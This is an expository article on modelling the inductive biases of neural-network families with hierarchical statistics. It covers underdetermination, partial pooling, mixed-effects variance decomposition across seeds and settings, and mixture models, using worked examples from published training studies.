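# Modelling the Inductive Biases of Trained Neural Networks with Hierarchical Statistical Models

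## Inductive biases, network families and hierarchical models

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The examples almost never determine the network's output for an input unlike any of them, and two networks that match the same examples perfectly may give different outputs for every other input. An *inductive bias* is whatever, other than the training data, leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another that fits the data equally well.

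Engineers seldom know in advance what inductive bias a network design has. One way to find out, borrowed from psychology, is to train many networks with the same design, record their predictions, and fit one statistical model to the whole group, much as a psychologist fits one model to many people's answers. The model is *hierarchical* in the statistical sense that its parameters for each network come from a distribution for the group. The term does not refer here to the layers of a network or the grammar of a sentence.

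### Why data leave the answer open

Take three points: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line $y = x$ passes through all of them. So does the curve $y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$, because the added product is zero at 0, at 1 and at 2. Between the points the two stay close (at $x = 1.5$ the line gives 1.5 and the curve 1.125), but at $x = 3$ the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Now multiply the added term by any constant $c$:

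$$y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

Every such curve fits the data exactly, and its value at $x = 3$ is $3 + 6c$, which can be any number. A fourth data point would leave the same problem at other inputs, since one could add a fourth factor to the product.

Grant (2022), in *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems*, calls this the problem of underdetermination and credits Tom Mitchell with first raising it for machine learning, in 1980. Mitchell argued that a statistical learner needs something beyond its data to generalise, and Grant uses "inductive bias" as a catch-all term for it. The term covers both constraints that a designer imposes deliberately and the side effects of choices made for other reasons, such as the architecture, weight initialisation scheme, optimisation method or number of weights.

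Bayesian statistics offers a way to write an inductive bias down. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to each candidate function $f$ before any data arrive, and then updates it on the data $D$:

$$p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\,p(f)$$

Suppose the learner's prior for $c$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The three points are equally probable under every value of $c$, so $p(D \mid f)$ is constant and updating on the points leaves the distribution for $c$ unchanged. Consider two learners that differ only in their priors, one with $s = 0.1$ and the other with $s = 1$. Both predict a value of 3 at $x = 3$, but the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.6 for the first and 6 for the second.

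For some training choices the matching prior can be derived on paper. Many practitioners use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, show for a one-layer network that this amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i (t_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_w^2} \sum_{ij} w_{ji}^2$$

where $t_i$ are the targets, $y_i$ the outputs and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the noise in the targets. The weights that minimise this sum are the most probable ones under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. Stopping training early after $t$ steps also acts like a prior in special cases: it has the effect of a penalty that shrinks as $1/t$. But these derivations need simple networks and convenient loss functions, as the same chapter concedes. For a deep network with a dozen interacting design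 choices nobody can write out the prior, and the remaining option is to estimate it from behaviour.

### Why one network cannot reveal its family's bias

A training program draws a network's initial weights at random and usually shuffles the order of the examples, and a single number, the *seed*, fixes all these random choices. A *network family* is a set of networks that share their design choices (architecture, training procedure, initialisation scheme) and differ only in these random choices. The definition comes from *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), which pairs each network family with a family of related datasets. Support for including the training procedure in the definition comes from *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), which uses controlled language-model experiments to argue that a coupled training pipeline, and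 not architecture alone, shapes how large models behave.

Suppose one network trained on the three points above outputs 5.4 at $x = 3$, which corresponds to $c = 0.4$. Every network of this design might land near 0.4, or the values of $c$ might scatter widely around zero, with this one on the high side. A single network isn't enough to tell which, because one value contains no information about spread.

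Real networks scatter like this. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the training distribution.

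The three researchers then tested the runs *out of distribution*, on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. They used an existing dataset, HANS, which includes sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail, such as answering "yes" whenever the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Someone who trained only one run could have concluded that this kind of BERT model ignores who did what to whom, or that it mostly handles this correctly, depending on the seed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that a learner with a weak inductive bias can end up at any of them. Their family is also narrow, because all 100 runs shared the same pretrained weights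 and so exclude any variation from pretraining.

A network that scores well on one test set may not score well on a second of the same kind. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines image classifiers for which a verifier can prove that small changes to an input do not change its classification. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so many of the seeds that did well on the first test set did not do well on the second.

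Averaging over seeds recovers some of the patterns that are hard to see in a single run. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), language models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds got quite different scores for human-like cognitive biases, some near zero and others much higher. The averages over seeds nonetheless correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model. Three seeds are enough to show that the scores vary but too few to measure the variation well, and averaging removes it.

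### The three levels

A hierarchical model keeps both the average and the variation. For a family of networks it has three levels, written here from the top down:

$$\eta \sim p(\eta)$$
$$\theta_j \sim p(\theta \mid \eta) \quad \text{for each network } j$$
$$y_{ij} \sim p(y \mid \theta_j) \quad \text{for each item } i \text{ put to network } j$$

The answers $y_{ij}$ are at the bottom. In the simplest case each is a 1 or a 0, and $\theta_j$ is network $j$'s underlying rate of 1s, the score it would reach on an unlimited number of similar items. The middle line describes how these rates vary across networks. The *population parameters* $\eta$ are at the top and describe the family as a whole, for instance through the mean and variance of the rates. Papers often call them hyperparameters, a word that machine learning also uses for training settings such as the learning rate. *A Deep Learning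 Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) presents a model with this structure and calls it a two-level model, though the count depends on whether the population parameters are treated as a separate level.

The answers come from a *behavioural dataset*, which pairs inputs with trained networks' predictions instead of the true answers, so a 1 need not mean "correct". If a 1 means, for example, that the network sorted an ambiguous object by shape instead of colour, then $\theta_j$ measures a preference and $\eta$ describes how that preference is distributed over the family. In the example of the three points, $\theta_j$ would be network $j$'s value of $c$, and the population parameters would be the mean of those values and their standard deviation $s$, which cannot be estimated from a single network.

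### Partial pooling

Suppose a family of networks has a mean rate of 0.60 and a between-network variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.20). One of its networks gets 9 out of 10 items right. What is the best estimate of that network's underlying rate?

The raw score is 0.90, but ten items make a noisy test. At a rate of 0.60 the sampling variance of the score is $0.6 \times 0.4 / 10 = 0.024$. The hierarchical estimate is a weighted average of the network's own score and the family mean, and the weight on the score is the share of the total variance that reflects real differences between networks:

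$$w = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.024} = 0.625$$

$$0.625 \times 0.90 + 0.375 \times 0.60 \approx 0.79$$

With 900 right out of 1,000, the sampling variance drops to 0.00024, the weight rises to 0.994, and the estimate is 0.898, very close to the raw score of 0.9. Statisticians call the pull towards the mean *shrinkage* and the whole procedure *partial pooling*. The less data there is on a network, the more its estimate depends on results from related networks.

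This arithmetic treats the scores as roughly normal. An exact version uses a beta prior, one of two priors that a case study for the statistical modelling language Stan applies to repeated right-or-wrong trials. The beta distribution with mean 0.60 and variance 0.04 has parameters 3 and 2, which is equivalent to having already seen the network get three of five items right. Nine more successes in ten trials bring the total to 12 out of 15, or 0.80. Both versions assume that a network's answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. Real test items differ in difficulty, and networks are usually tested on the same ones, so a serious analysis also needs a term for the items.

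The between-network variance determines how much pooling takes place. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) illustrates this with data on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in eight schools. Setting the variance between schools to zero gives complete pooling, in which all eight share one estimate. An infinite variance gives no pooling, so each school's estimate uses only its own data. The hierarchical model estimates the variance and pools partially. The no-pooling model fitted the observed scores best, but it used eight parameters, and after a correction for this the single shared estimate did better. The no-pooling model also makes no prediction about a ninth school, which is a more serious problem here because a family's inductive bias concerns networks that nobody has trained yet. The model in the running example does make predictions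 for new networks, giving a rate of 0.60 for the next seed, give or take 0.20.

How much the correction matters depends on the family. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on one language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. The ratio of the squares gives a weight of about 0.07. Differences between the smaller model's runs were therefore mostly noise, and a run that beats the average by a full point on this test would be expected to beat it by less than a tenth of a point on an unlimited one. For the larger model, which differs in little but size, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08. The weight is about 0.86, so the differences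 between its runs were mostly real.

Hierarchical models take more computation to fit than separate analyses. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) acknowledges this, but also notes that textbooks recommend partial pooling by default, and describes newer methods that handle more than 250,000 individuals. Few network families are nearly that large, because someone has to train every member.

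### One best value or a distribution of values

The population parameters were known in the running example, but in practice they have to be estimated from the data. There are two common ways to do this.

*Type II maximum likelihood* looks for the single value of $\eta$ that makes the observed answers most probable once the individual networks' parameters have been averaged out:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\max_\eta \prod_j \int p(y_j \mid \theta_j)\,p(\theta_j \mid \eta)\,d\theta_j$$

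Ordinary maximum likelihood would choose the best $\theta_j$ for each network. Type II maximum likelihood averages over all values of $\theta_j$ and chooses the $\eta$ that maximises the resulting marginal likelihood. A fully Bayesian analysis also gives $\eta$ a prior and keeps the whole posterior distribution $p(\eta \mid y)$, so uncertainty about the family carries through to every later conclusion.

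The two methods tend to agree when there are many networks but can disagree badly when there are few. Suppose three networks answer ten items each and score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. These scores differ by less than we would expect from sampling noise alone, so type II maximum likelihood estimates the between-network variance as exactly zero and gives all three networks the same rate. Yet under the normal approximation used above, the scores are only about 3.4 times as probable with a variance of zero as with a variance of 0.04. A full posterior would still give weight to the larger variance. The point estimate discards it, and a reader could easily mistake "no variation detected" for "no variation".

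Grant used point estimates for the network families in the thesis, called this standard practice, and named the full posterior as an improvement for later work. Grant writes that the fitted parameters capture the family's implicit *prior* over functions, while Li and colleagues use "posterior" in an almost identical sentence in their paper on the same method. "Prior" is right for untrained networks, but "posterior" is more exact for trained networks because they have already learned from their training data. In the example of the three points, the prior and posterior coincide because the data carry no information about $c$. This suggests looking for a family's inductive bias at inputs on which the training data have the least bearing.

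### From people to networks

Cognitive scientists developed this approach for human learners, whose inner workings are also hard to inspect. *Learning to Learn Functions* (Li, Callaway and colleagues, 2023) examined how people guess the height of a curve from a few visible points. It used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to model people's expectations. One of its parameters, the lengthscale, sets how far an input must change before the function's value changes much. Gaussian processes with lengthscales of 1 and 8, fitted to the same points, make nearly identical predictions close to the points and very different ones in the gaps, as the curves with different values of $c$ did.

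In the first of three experiments, 81 people made predictions for ten training curves. One group saw curves centred on a height of 95, and the other saw the same curves moved down to 45. Both groups then made predictions for the same five test plots, and their predictions differed systematically because they had learned what sort of function to expect. Li and colleagues modelled this as hierarchical inference, in which each curve informs a distribution over the parameters of the Gaussian process and that distribution guides predictions for the next curve. The model averaged over the parameters instead of choosing a single best value, and it came closest to people's answers when it updated on the test points as well as on the training curves.

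Some of the same researchers applied this approach to machines while the work on people continued. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Meta-learning inductive biases of learning systems with Gaussian processes*, Li, Grant and Griffiths proposed inferring a learning system's inductive biases from observations of its behaviour. Grant's thesis developed the proposal a year later. The central idea is to treat the way a population of systems extrapolates as evidence of a systematic inductive bias, without examining the systems' internal workings. Griffiths and colleagues call this direction "Bayesian inference as a model of neural networks", to distinguish it from older projects that made networks carry out Bayesian inference or applied Bayesian inference to their weights.

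Ku, Campbell and colleagues, including Griffiths, argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that a Bayesian model of a neural network can be useful even if the network does not literally apply Bayes' rule. The model describes the problem the network solves and what an ideal solution would look like, and the network's departures from that ideal show what still needs explaining. This is the most abstract of the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished. Such models are also practical, they add, because companies keep the weights and training data of many leading systems private, so outsiders often have only behaviour to study.

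Their examples include GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. This looks very much like the influence of a prior. But GPT-4 is a single trained network, and finding out how far other runs of the same design would share its preference requires training more networks.

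## Building a population of networks and dividing up its variation

Anyone who trains more networks has to decide what the networks will share and what will vary. If only the seed varies, the population can show how much the results of one training recipe depend on chance, but not how a different learning rate would have changed them.

### Choosing what varies

One seed usually controls several things at once. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch 25 times, with new initial weights and a new order of training text each time. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did much the same for text-generating models of five sizes. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so changing the seed changes the content of the sequences as well as their order.

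If two of these networks disagree, nobody can tell whether the initial weights or the data order caused it, because both differ. A *crossed design*, which trains every combination of the factors, would separate their effects. A researcher could draw five sets of initial weights and five data orders, train all 25 combinations, and check whether networks with the same initial weights resemble each other more than networks with the same data order. The drawback is that the 25 networks include only five draws of each factor instead of 25.

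Training sets can vary too. In *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), networks learned from images of human brain tissue, and the statistical model had a separate term for the subset of brains each network was trained on. Training settings can come from a grid or from random draws. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) studied three image classifiers that learn from a few examples. They combined each classifier with two optimisers and ten seeds, drew 15 random configurations of training settings for every seed, and ran each configuration ten times with nothing changed, for a total of 9,000 training runs. They repeated identical runs because training software can give different results even with the seed fixed.

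A behavioural dataset for measuring a bias needs test inputs on which the candidate generalisations disagree, and training data that do not settle which one a network should learn. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models choose between "play" and "plays". In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb follows a tree-based rule, which depends on sentence structure and makes the verb agree with its subject, "dogs". A linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "donkey", and give "plays". Both rules give "play" in "Dogs play the cello", so sentences like that cannot show which rule a network has learned.

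### When networks are exchangeable

Treating each network's parameters as a draw from a common distribution makes sense if the networks are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the joint probability of their results. In practice, before seeing any results, nobody should have a reason to expect better ones from network 3 than from network 7. Networks that differ only in arbitrarily chosen seeds meet this condition by construction. If a researcher trains twenty networks and publishes only the best five, those five are no longer exchangeable with the next network someone trains.

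The original BERT may not belong in the same population as the 25 new runs. On most tasks it scored within their range, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. If all 26 networks were exchangeable, the original would come first or last on any given task with probability 2/26, or about 8%. One or two such results in ten tests would not be surprising, so the rankings alone are weak evidence. But Sellam and colleagues used a more recent collection of text for the new runs, longer sequences for most of training and more training steps. These known differences are a better reason to leave the original out.

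Networks with different learning rates can still be conditionally exchangeable, meaning that those with the same learning rate are exchangeable with each other, provided the model has a term for learning rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists conditional exchangeability among three assumptions behind any division of variance. The others are that effects are additive apart from pairwise interactions, and that the random effects are independent with a mean of zero. Test items can be exchangeable too, but different wordings of a question count as exchangeable only if they all measure the same thing.

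Exchangeable networks can differ from one another. Among the ten largest PolyPythias, with 410 million weights each, seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually poor scores. No one could have predicted that these two seeds would do badly, so they belong in the population. Leaving them out would lead us to underestimate the risk that the next seed fails.

### Separating architecture, training and data

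People often speak of the inductive bias of an architecture, as if it were a fixed property like the number of layers. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested this with 430 networks. They compared ordinary random initial weights with *meta-learned* ones, which an outer training process tunes over many tasks so that the network can learn a new task quickly. In one experiment the networks saw five examples each of 20 handwritten characters and then had to classify new ones. These are the accuracies on alphabets that the networks had never met:

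| Architecture | Random initial weights | Meta-learned on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-learned on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

The effect of architecture on this task depends on the initial weights and on the data used to meta-learn them. A convolutional network outperforms a transformer by 62 percentage points with random initial weights, by 34 with weights meta-learned on the ancient alphabets, and by 5 with weights meta-learned on all the alphabets.

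Every architecture failed on tasks far from those it had meta-learned. Networks that had meta-learned arithmetic with moduli from 1 to 20 had a mean squared error below 0.3 on those moduli and above 50 on moduli from 21 to 40. The LSTM had the lowest error on the familiar moduli and the highest on the new ones, so the ranking of the architectures depended on which moduli were tested. The meta-learning method tunes learning rates along with the initial weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the initial weights.

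Yamaguchi and colleagues held the architecture fixed and varied the earlier data. They first trained small GPT-2 models on English, German, Russian or Japanese text, with or without sentences that favour the tree-based rule. They then trained every model on English text with such sentences removed. On a benchmark of artificial English sentences, where chance is 50%, including those sentences in the first stage raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% for English, from 52.8% to 54.5% for German, and by about a point or less for Russian and Japanese. On a smaller benchmark of natural sentences, including them in the German text lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The transfer failed when both stages used English but assigned different token numbers to the same words.

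So the final English text was ambiguous for every model, and the models still leaned towards the tree-based rule to different degrees. The earlier text is part of the inductive bias for the second stage, since it affects that stage only through its starting weights, but it is data for training as a whole. Anyone describing a bias therefore needs to specify which data the learner is generalising from.

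To separate the sources of variation, a study would train several networks with different random seeds for every combination of architecture, training procedure and data family. Existing models seldom cover every combination, because developers choose architectures and datasets together. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which studies social rather than inductive bias, tried to estimate the effects of individual architectures and datasets across published image-and-text models. The fitting procedure did not converge until the analysis grouped architectures and datasets into broader families.

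### How many networks, and at what cost

Each MultiBERT took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, for a total of 43,200 across all 25. The release lets other researchers study the population without retraining the networks, and includes 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. The PolyPythias combine 45 new runs with five older ones to provide ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. Van der Wal and colleagues also list ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes, and ten versions of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 whose checkpoints are not public. All of these models are small compared with current commercial ones.

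Ten or 25 networks are enough to estimate a family's average fairly well, but estimating the variance among its networks takes more. If $J$ networks have normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$. That is 100% for three networks, 47% for ten, 29% for 25 and 14% for 100. Using simulated data, the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimated a variance of 0.077 from three language models, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

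Estimated variances also help researchers plan a study. *Samples, Sources, Space* uses them to calculate the smallest difference between configurations that its design had an 80% chance of detecting. For two families with $J$ networks each and a between-network standard deviation $\sigma$, that difference is roughly $2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/J}$, ignoring noise from the test items. The larger BERT model discussed earlier had a $\sigma$ of about 2.1 percentage points, so five runs per family would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 points, and 25 runs would give the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.7 points.

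An option that uses less compute may be to get more information from each run. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) uses the correlation between early training signals and final results to make estimates of average performance more precise. Such adjustments can also make an estimate worse, so the paper checks its intervals by resampling from 50 trained runs.

### The linear mixed-effects model

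The simplest hierarchical model for such a population is

$$Y = X\beta + Zb + \varepsilon, \qquad b \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Lambda)$$

where $Y$ is a long column of scores, one for each test of a network on an item. The entries of $\beta$ are *fixed effects*, separate numbers for conditions of interest in their own right, such as two architectures. The entries of $b$ are *random effects*, which represent a sample from a larger population, such as the seeds that someone happened to use. The matrices $X$ and $Z$ record which effects apply to which score, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

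For network $j$ and item $i$, with $x_j$ equal to 1 for one architecture and 0 for the other, the model might be

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_j + u_j + v_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average difference between the architectures, $u_j$ is how far network $j$ lies above or below the average for its architecture, and $v_i$ is how easy item $i$ is. The fitting program estimates the variances $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, called the *variance components*. Two scores from one network have a covariance of $\sigma_u^2$ because they share $u_j$, and two scores on one item have a covariance of $\sigma_v^2$. An ordinary regression sets both covariances to zero, so it treats a thousand answers from one network as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about its architecture.

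In terms of the three-level model, $\beta$ and the variance components are the population parameters, and the estimates of $u_j$ are partially pooled. When answers are 1 or 0, the same sum models the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any real value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) fits such a model to trained robot controllers, with random effects for each task and for each training seed within a task. It warns against reading its interval for the average effect as a prediction for a new task. The same caution applies to seeds, because an estimate of the family mean can be precise even when the next network is very hard to predict.

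The *Multi-Bootstrap* of Sellam and colleagues does not assume a normal distribution. It draws seeds and test items at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. It works well for comparing two training procedures, especially when each altered network can be paired with an unaltered one from the same pretraining run. But it estimates the uncertainty of an average and does not by itself divide the variation among its sources.

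### A worked case in text summarisation

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, applied mixed-effects models to BART+R3F, a method of fine-tuning the language model BART to summarise text. During training, R3F penalises changes in the model's output caused by adding a little random noise to the input, and a number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rouge-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The developers of BART+R3F had reported a Rouge-1 score of 44.38 on news articles, against 44.16 for plain BART.

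Hagmann and colleagues retrained both systems, and the best R3F network again beat the best plain one, by 44.72 to 44.15. They then looked at the whole grid of settings that the developers had given: three values of $\lambda$ (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1), two noise distributions and five seeds. In the terminology used here, these 30 configurations are six network families of five members each. The researchers tested for a difference between the systems by comparing the likelihoods of two mixed-effects models, one with a common mean for both systems and one with separate means. On average, however, R3F scored 41.06, three points below plain BART, and the difference was highly significant.

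Both comparisons are correct. A user with time to tune $\lambda$ cares about the best configuration, where R3F is slightly ahead, while a user who has to pick a value from the grid without testing it cares about the average. Plain BART has no $\lambda$, so its users can't pick a bad value. R3F's average depends heavily on the grid, and it might have been better if the grid had not included 0.1. Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no formal criteria for choosing such ranges.

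Next they divided up the variance of R3F's Rouge-1 scores. The shares below come from dividing each published variance by the total, 0.01658:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item summarised | 0.00923 | 55.7% |
| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0.00254 | 15.3% |
| Seed | 0.00012 | 0.7% |
| Noise distribution | 0.00005 | 0.3% |
| Residual | 0.00464 | 28.0% |

The percentages printed in the paper are slightly different (55.8% for the items, 15.0% for $\lambda$, 0.7% for the seed and 27.1% for the residual) and add up to less than 100%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions.

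The share for the items is also the *reliability coefficient*,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between the objects of measurement and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the sum of all the other components. By a common rule of thumb, a value between 50% and 75% is moderate and anything below 50% is poor. With Rouge-L, a related score based on the longest shared sequence of words, the coefficient was 47.9%, and $\lambda$ accounted for 28.4% of the variance.

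Reliability depends on what a study is trying to tell apart. High reliability here means that the scores separate easy articles from hard ones, whichever configuration produced the network. That is useful for judging a benchmark, but someone studying a family's inductive bias wants to compare networks or settings, so the variation between articles is not the variation of interest.

The components for the training settings are also estimated from very few values, three of $\lambda$ and two noise distributions, so the figure of 15.3% is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. There is good evidence that $\lambda$ mattered, but it doesn't show how much $\lambda$ would matter over a wider range of values.

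The seed component, at 0.7%, measures only how far a seed raises or lowers the scores on all articles together. If one seed does better on sports reports and another on court reports, their averages stay about the same and the difference ends up in the residual. Among the PolyPythias, for example, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, but agreement between their individual answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small seed component is therefore not evidence that the networks generalise alike.

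The DECoVaC results need the same care. The variances were 0.0017922 for training settings, 0.0000309 for seeds and 0.0004338 for the residual, so settings account for 79% of the total and seeds for 1.4%. As written, the model gives each seed number the same effect on all three classifiers. But there is little reason to expect a seed that helps one architecture to help another, so most of the real variation between seeds is probably counted in the residual.

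### Interactions between settings and inputs

Variation that the main effects miss is often where an inductive bias appears. Hagmann and colleagues extended their model with a property $d$ of the input, such as how easy an article is to read:

$$Y = \beta + \beta_d d + (\beta_c + \beta_{cd}\, d)\,\mathbb{I}_c + b_s + \varepsilon$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_c$ is 1 for R3F and 0 for plain BART, and $b_s$ is the random effect of the article. The *interaction* $\beta_{cd}$ is the difference between the two systems' slopes. The best R3F network gained more from easy articles than the best plain BART network, and its advantage was mostly on readable articles with common words, which made up less than a quarter of the data. Within R3F, networks with $\lambda = 0.1$ did worse than the others, and their scores fell more as the words became rarer.

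These interactions show where a method performs well. To measure a bias, the outcome has to record which generalisation the network chose. Suppose $Y_{ij} = 1$ when network $j$ follows the tree-based rule on sentence $i$, and let $d_i$ be the number of nouns between subject and verb. A suitable model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_j + (\beta_2 + \beta_3 x_j + w_j)\, d_i + u_j + v_i$$

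where $x_j$ is now a training setting. Imagine that networks with a low learning rate follow the tree-based rule 60% of the time at any distance, while networks with a high one follow it 60% of the time across one noun and 30% across four. The high learning rate then brings a bias towards nearby words, and $\beta_3$ is negative. If the training data contained no sentences on which the rules disagree, the data cannot have taught the networks that difference directly.

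The *random slope* $w_j$ lets networks in the same family respond differently to distance, and its variance measures how much their responses differ. Leaving it out would make the estimate of $\beta_3$ look more certain than it is, because the model would treat many sentences from a few unusual networks as independent evidence.

The experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues would suit a model of this kind. They crossed the presence of earlier evidence with its language, giving eight conditions, and reported accuracies averaged over seeds. Accuracy measures a bias here because the correct English rule is the tree-based one and the final training text does not determine which rule to learn. A mixed-effects model of the individual answers would also show how much the seeds differ.

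### Bayesian versions for AI evaluations

Most work since Hagmann and colleagues has been about evaluating finished systems. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a software package for fully Bayesian models of this kind. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) first applied it to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated accuracy was 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the items would be close to the reasoning score, because there were about five times as many reasoning items, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two scores.

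With only two domains, the prior has a lot of influence. The two scores are about 1.8 apart in log-odds, but the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of only 0.1. Luettgau and colleagues call such priors mildly informative and argue that stating a prior openly lets others criticise it. A study with three seeds would have the same problem, and should report how its results change under a wider prior.

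In another of their examples, four language models attempted 165 multi-step tasks that require tools, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a language model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted these results better than one without separate rates.

Later work has used variance decomposition for several purposes. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) assesses the reliability of automated graders in the same analysis that answers the main research question. *DEPART* (2026) divides differences in accuracy between languages into a part due to the language itself and parts due to its interactions with the model and the benchmark. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model rather than classical analysis of variance, partly because partial pooling stabilises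 the estimates for combinations with little data. By contrast, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends frequentist methods for small evaluations, though it concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

These studies supply good tools for modelling families of networks, but most of their findings are not about such families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 are each a single trained network, and a 1 in the data means a correct answer. A high score may result from a helpful inductive bias, more training data on the topic or a larger network, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

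### What normal random effects rule out

The standard mixed-effects model gives the networks' deviations $u_j$ a normal distribution, which has one peak, is symmetric around the mean and produces very few extreme values. This distribution fits poorly when two runs out of ten fail, as happened among the largest PolyPythias. The failed runs inflate the estimated variance, so the model overestimates the variation among the eight ordinary runs. Because the distribution is symmetric, the model also predicts unusually good runs as often as unusually bad ones.

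Working in log-odds lets the model represent some populations with two peaks. A normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4 has two peaks when converted back to probabilities, one towards 0 and one towards 1. But a normal distribution still cannot represent a family in which half the networks follow a rule 20% of the time and the other half follow it 70% of the time. The fitted mean would then describe a network that training never produces, and the model would need a distribution with more than one peak at its middle level.

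## When training runs fall into separate groups

A *mixture model* is a distribution that can have more than one peak. It suits families in which each run learns one of a few distinct rules, depending on the seed.

### Components and weights

A mixture model has a *component distribution* $f_k$ for each group of networks and a *mixing weight* $\pi_k$, the share of the family that belongs to the group. The density of a network's score $y$ is the weighted sum

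$$p(y) = \sum_k \pi_k f_k(y), \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1$$

This is the same as drawing each network in two steps. A random label $z_j$ first puts network $j$ in group $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and the score then comes from that group's distribution. Nobody observes the label, but Bayes' rule gives its probability from the score:

$$P(z_j = k \mid y_j) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(y_j)}{\sum_l \pi_l f_l(y_j)}$$

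The family described earlier, split evenly between rates of 20% and 70%, needs two components, one centred on each rate, with weights of 0.5 each. In the three-level model, the mixture replaces the single distribution in the middle line. The population parameters are then the mixing weights and the mean and spread of each component.

The mixing weights can change with the data, the training settings or the size of the network. With two groups, a simple choice is

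$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \alpha + \beta \log s$$

where $\pi$ is the share of successful runs and $s$ is the network's size. The components can change with size too, so the family's average score may rise either because more runs succeed or because the successful ones do better.

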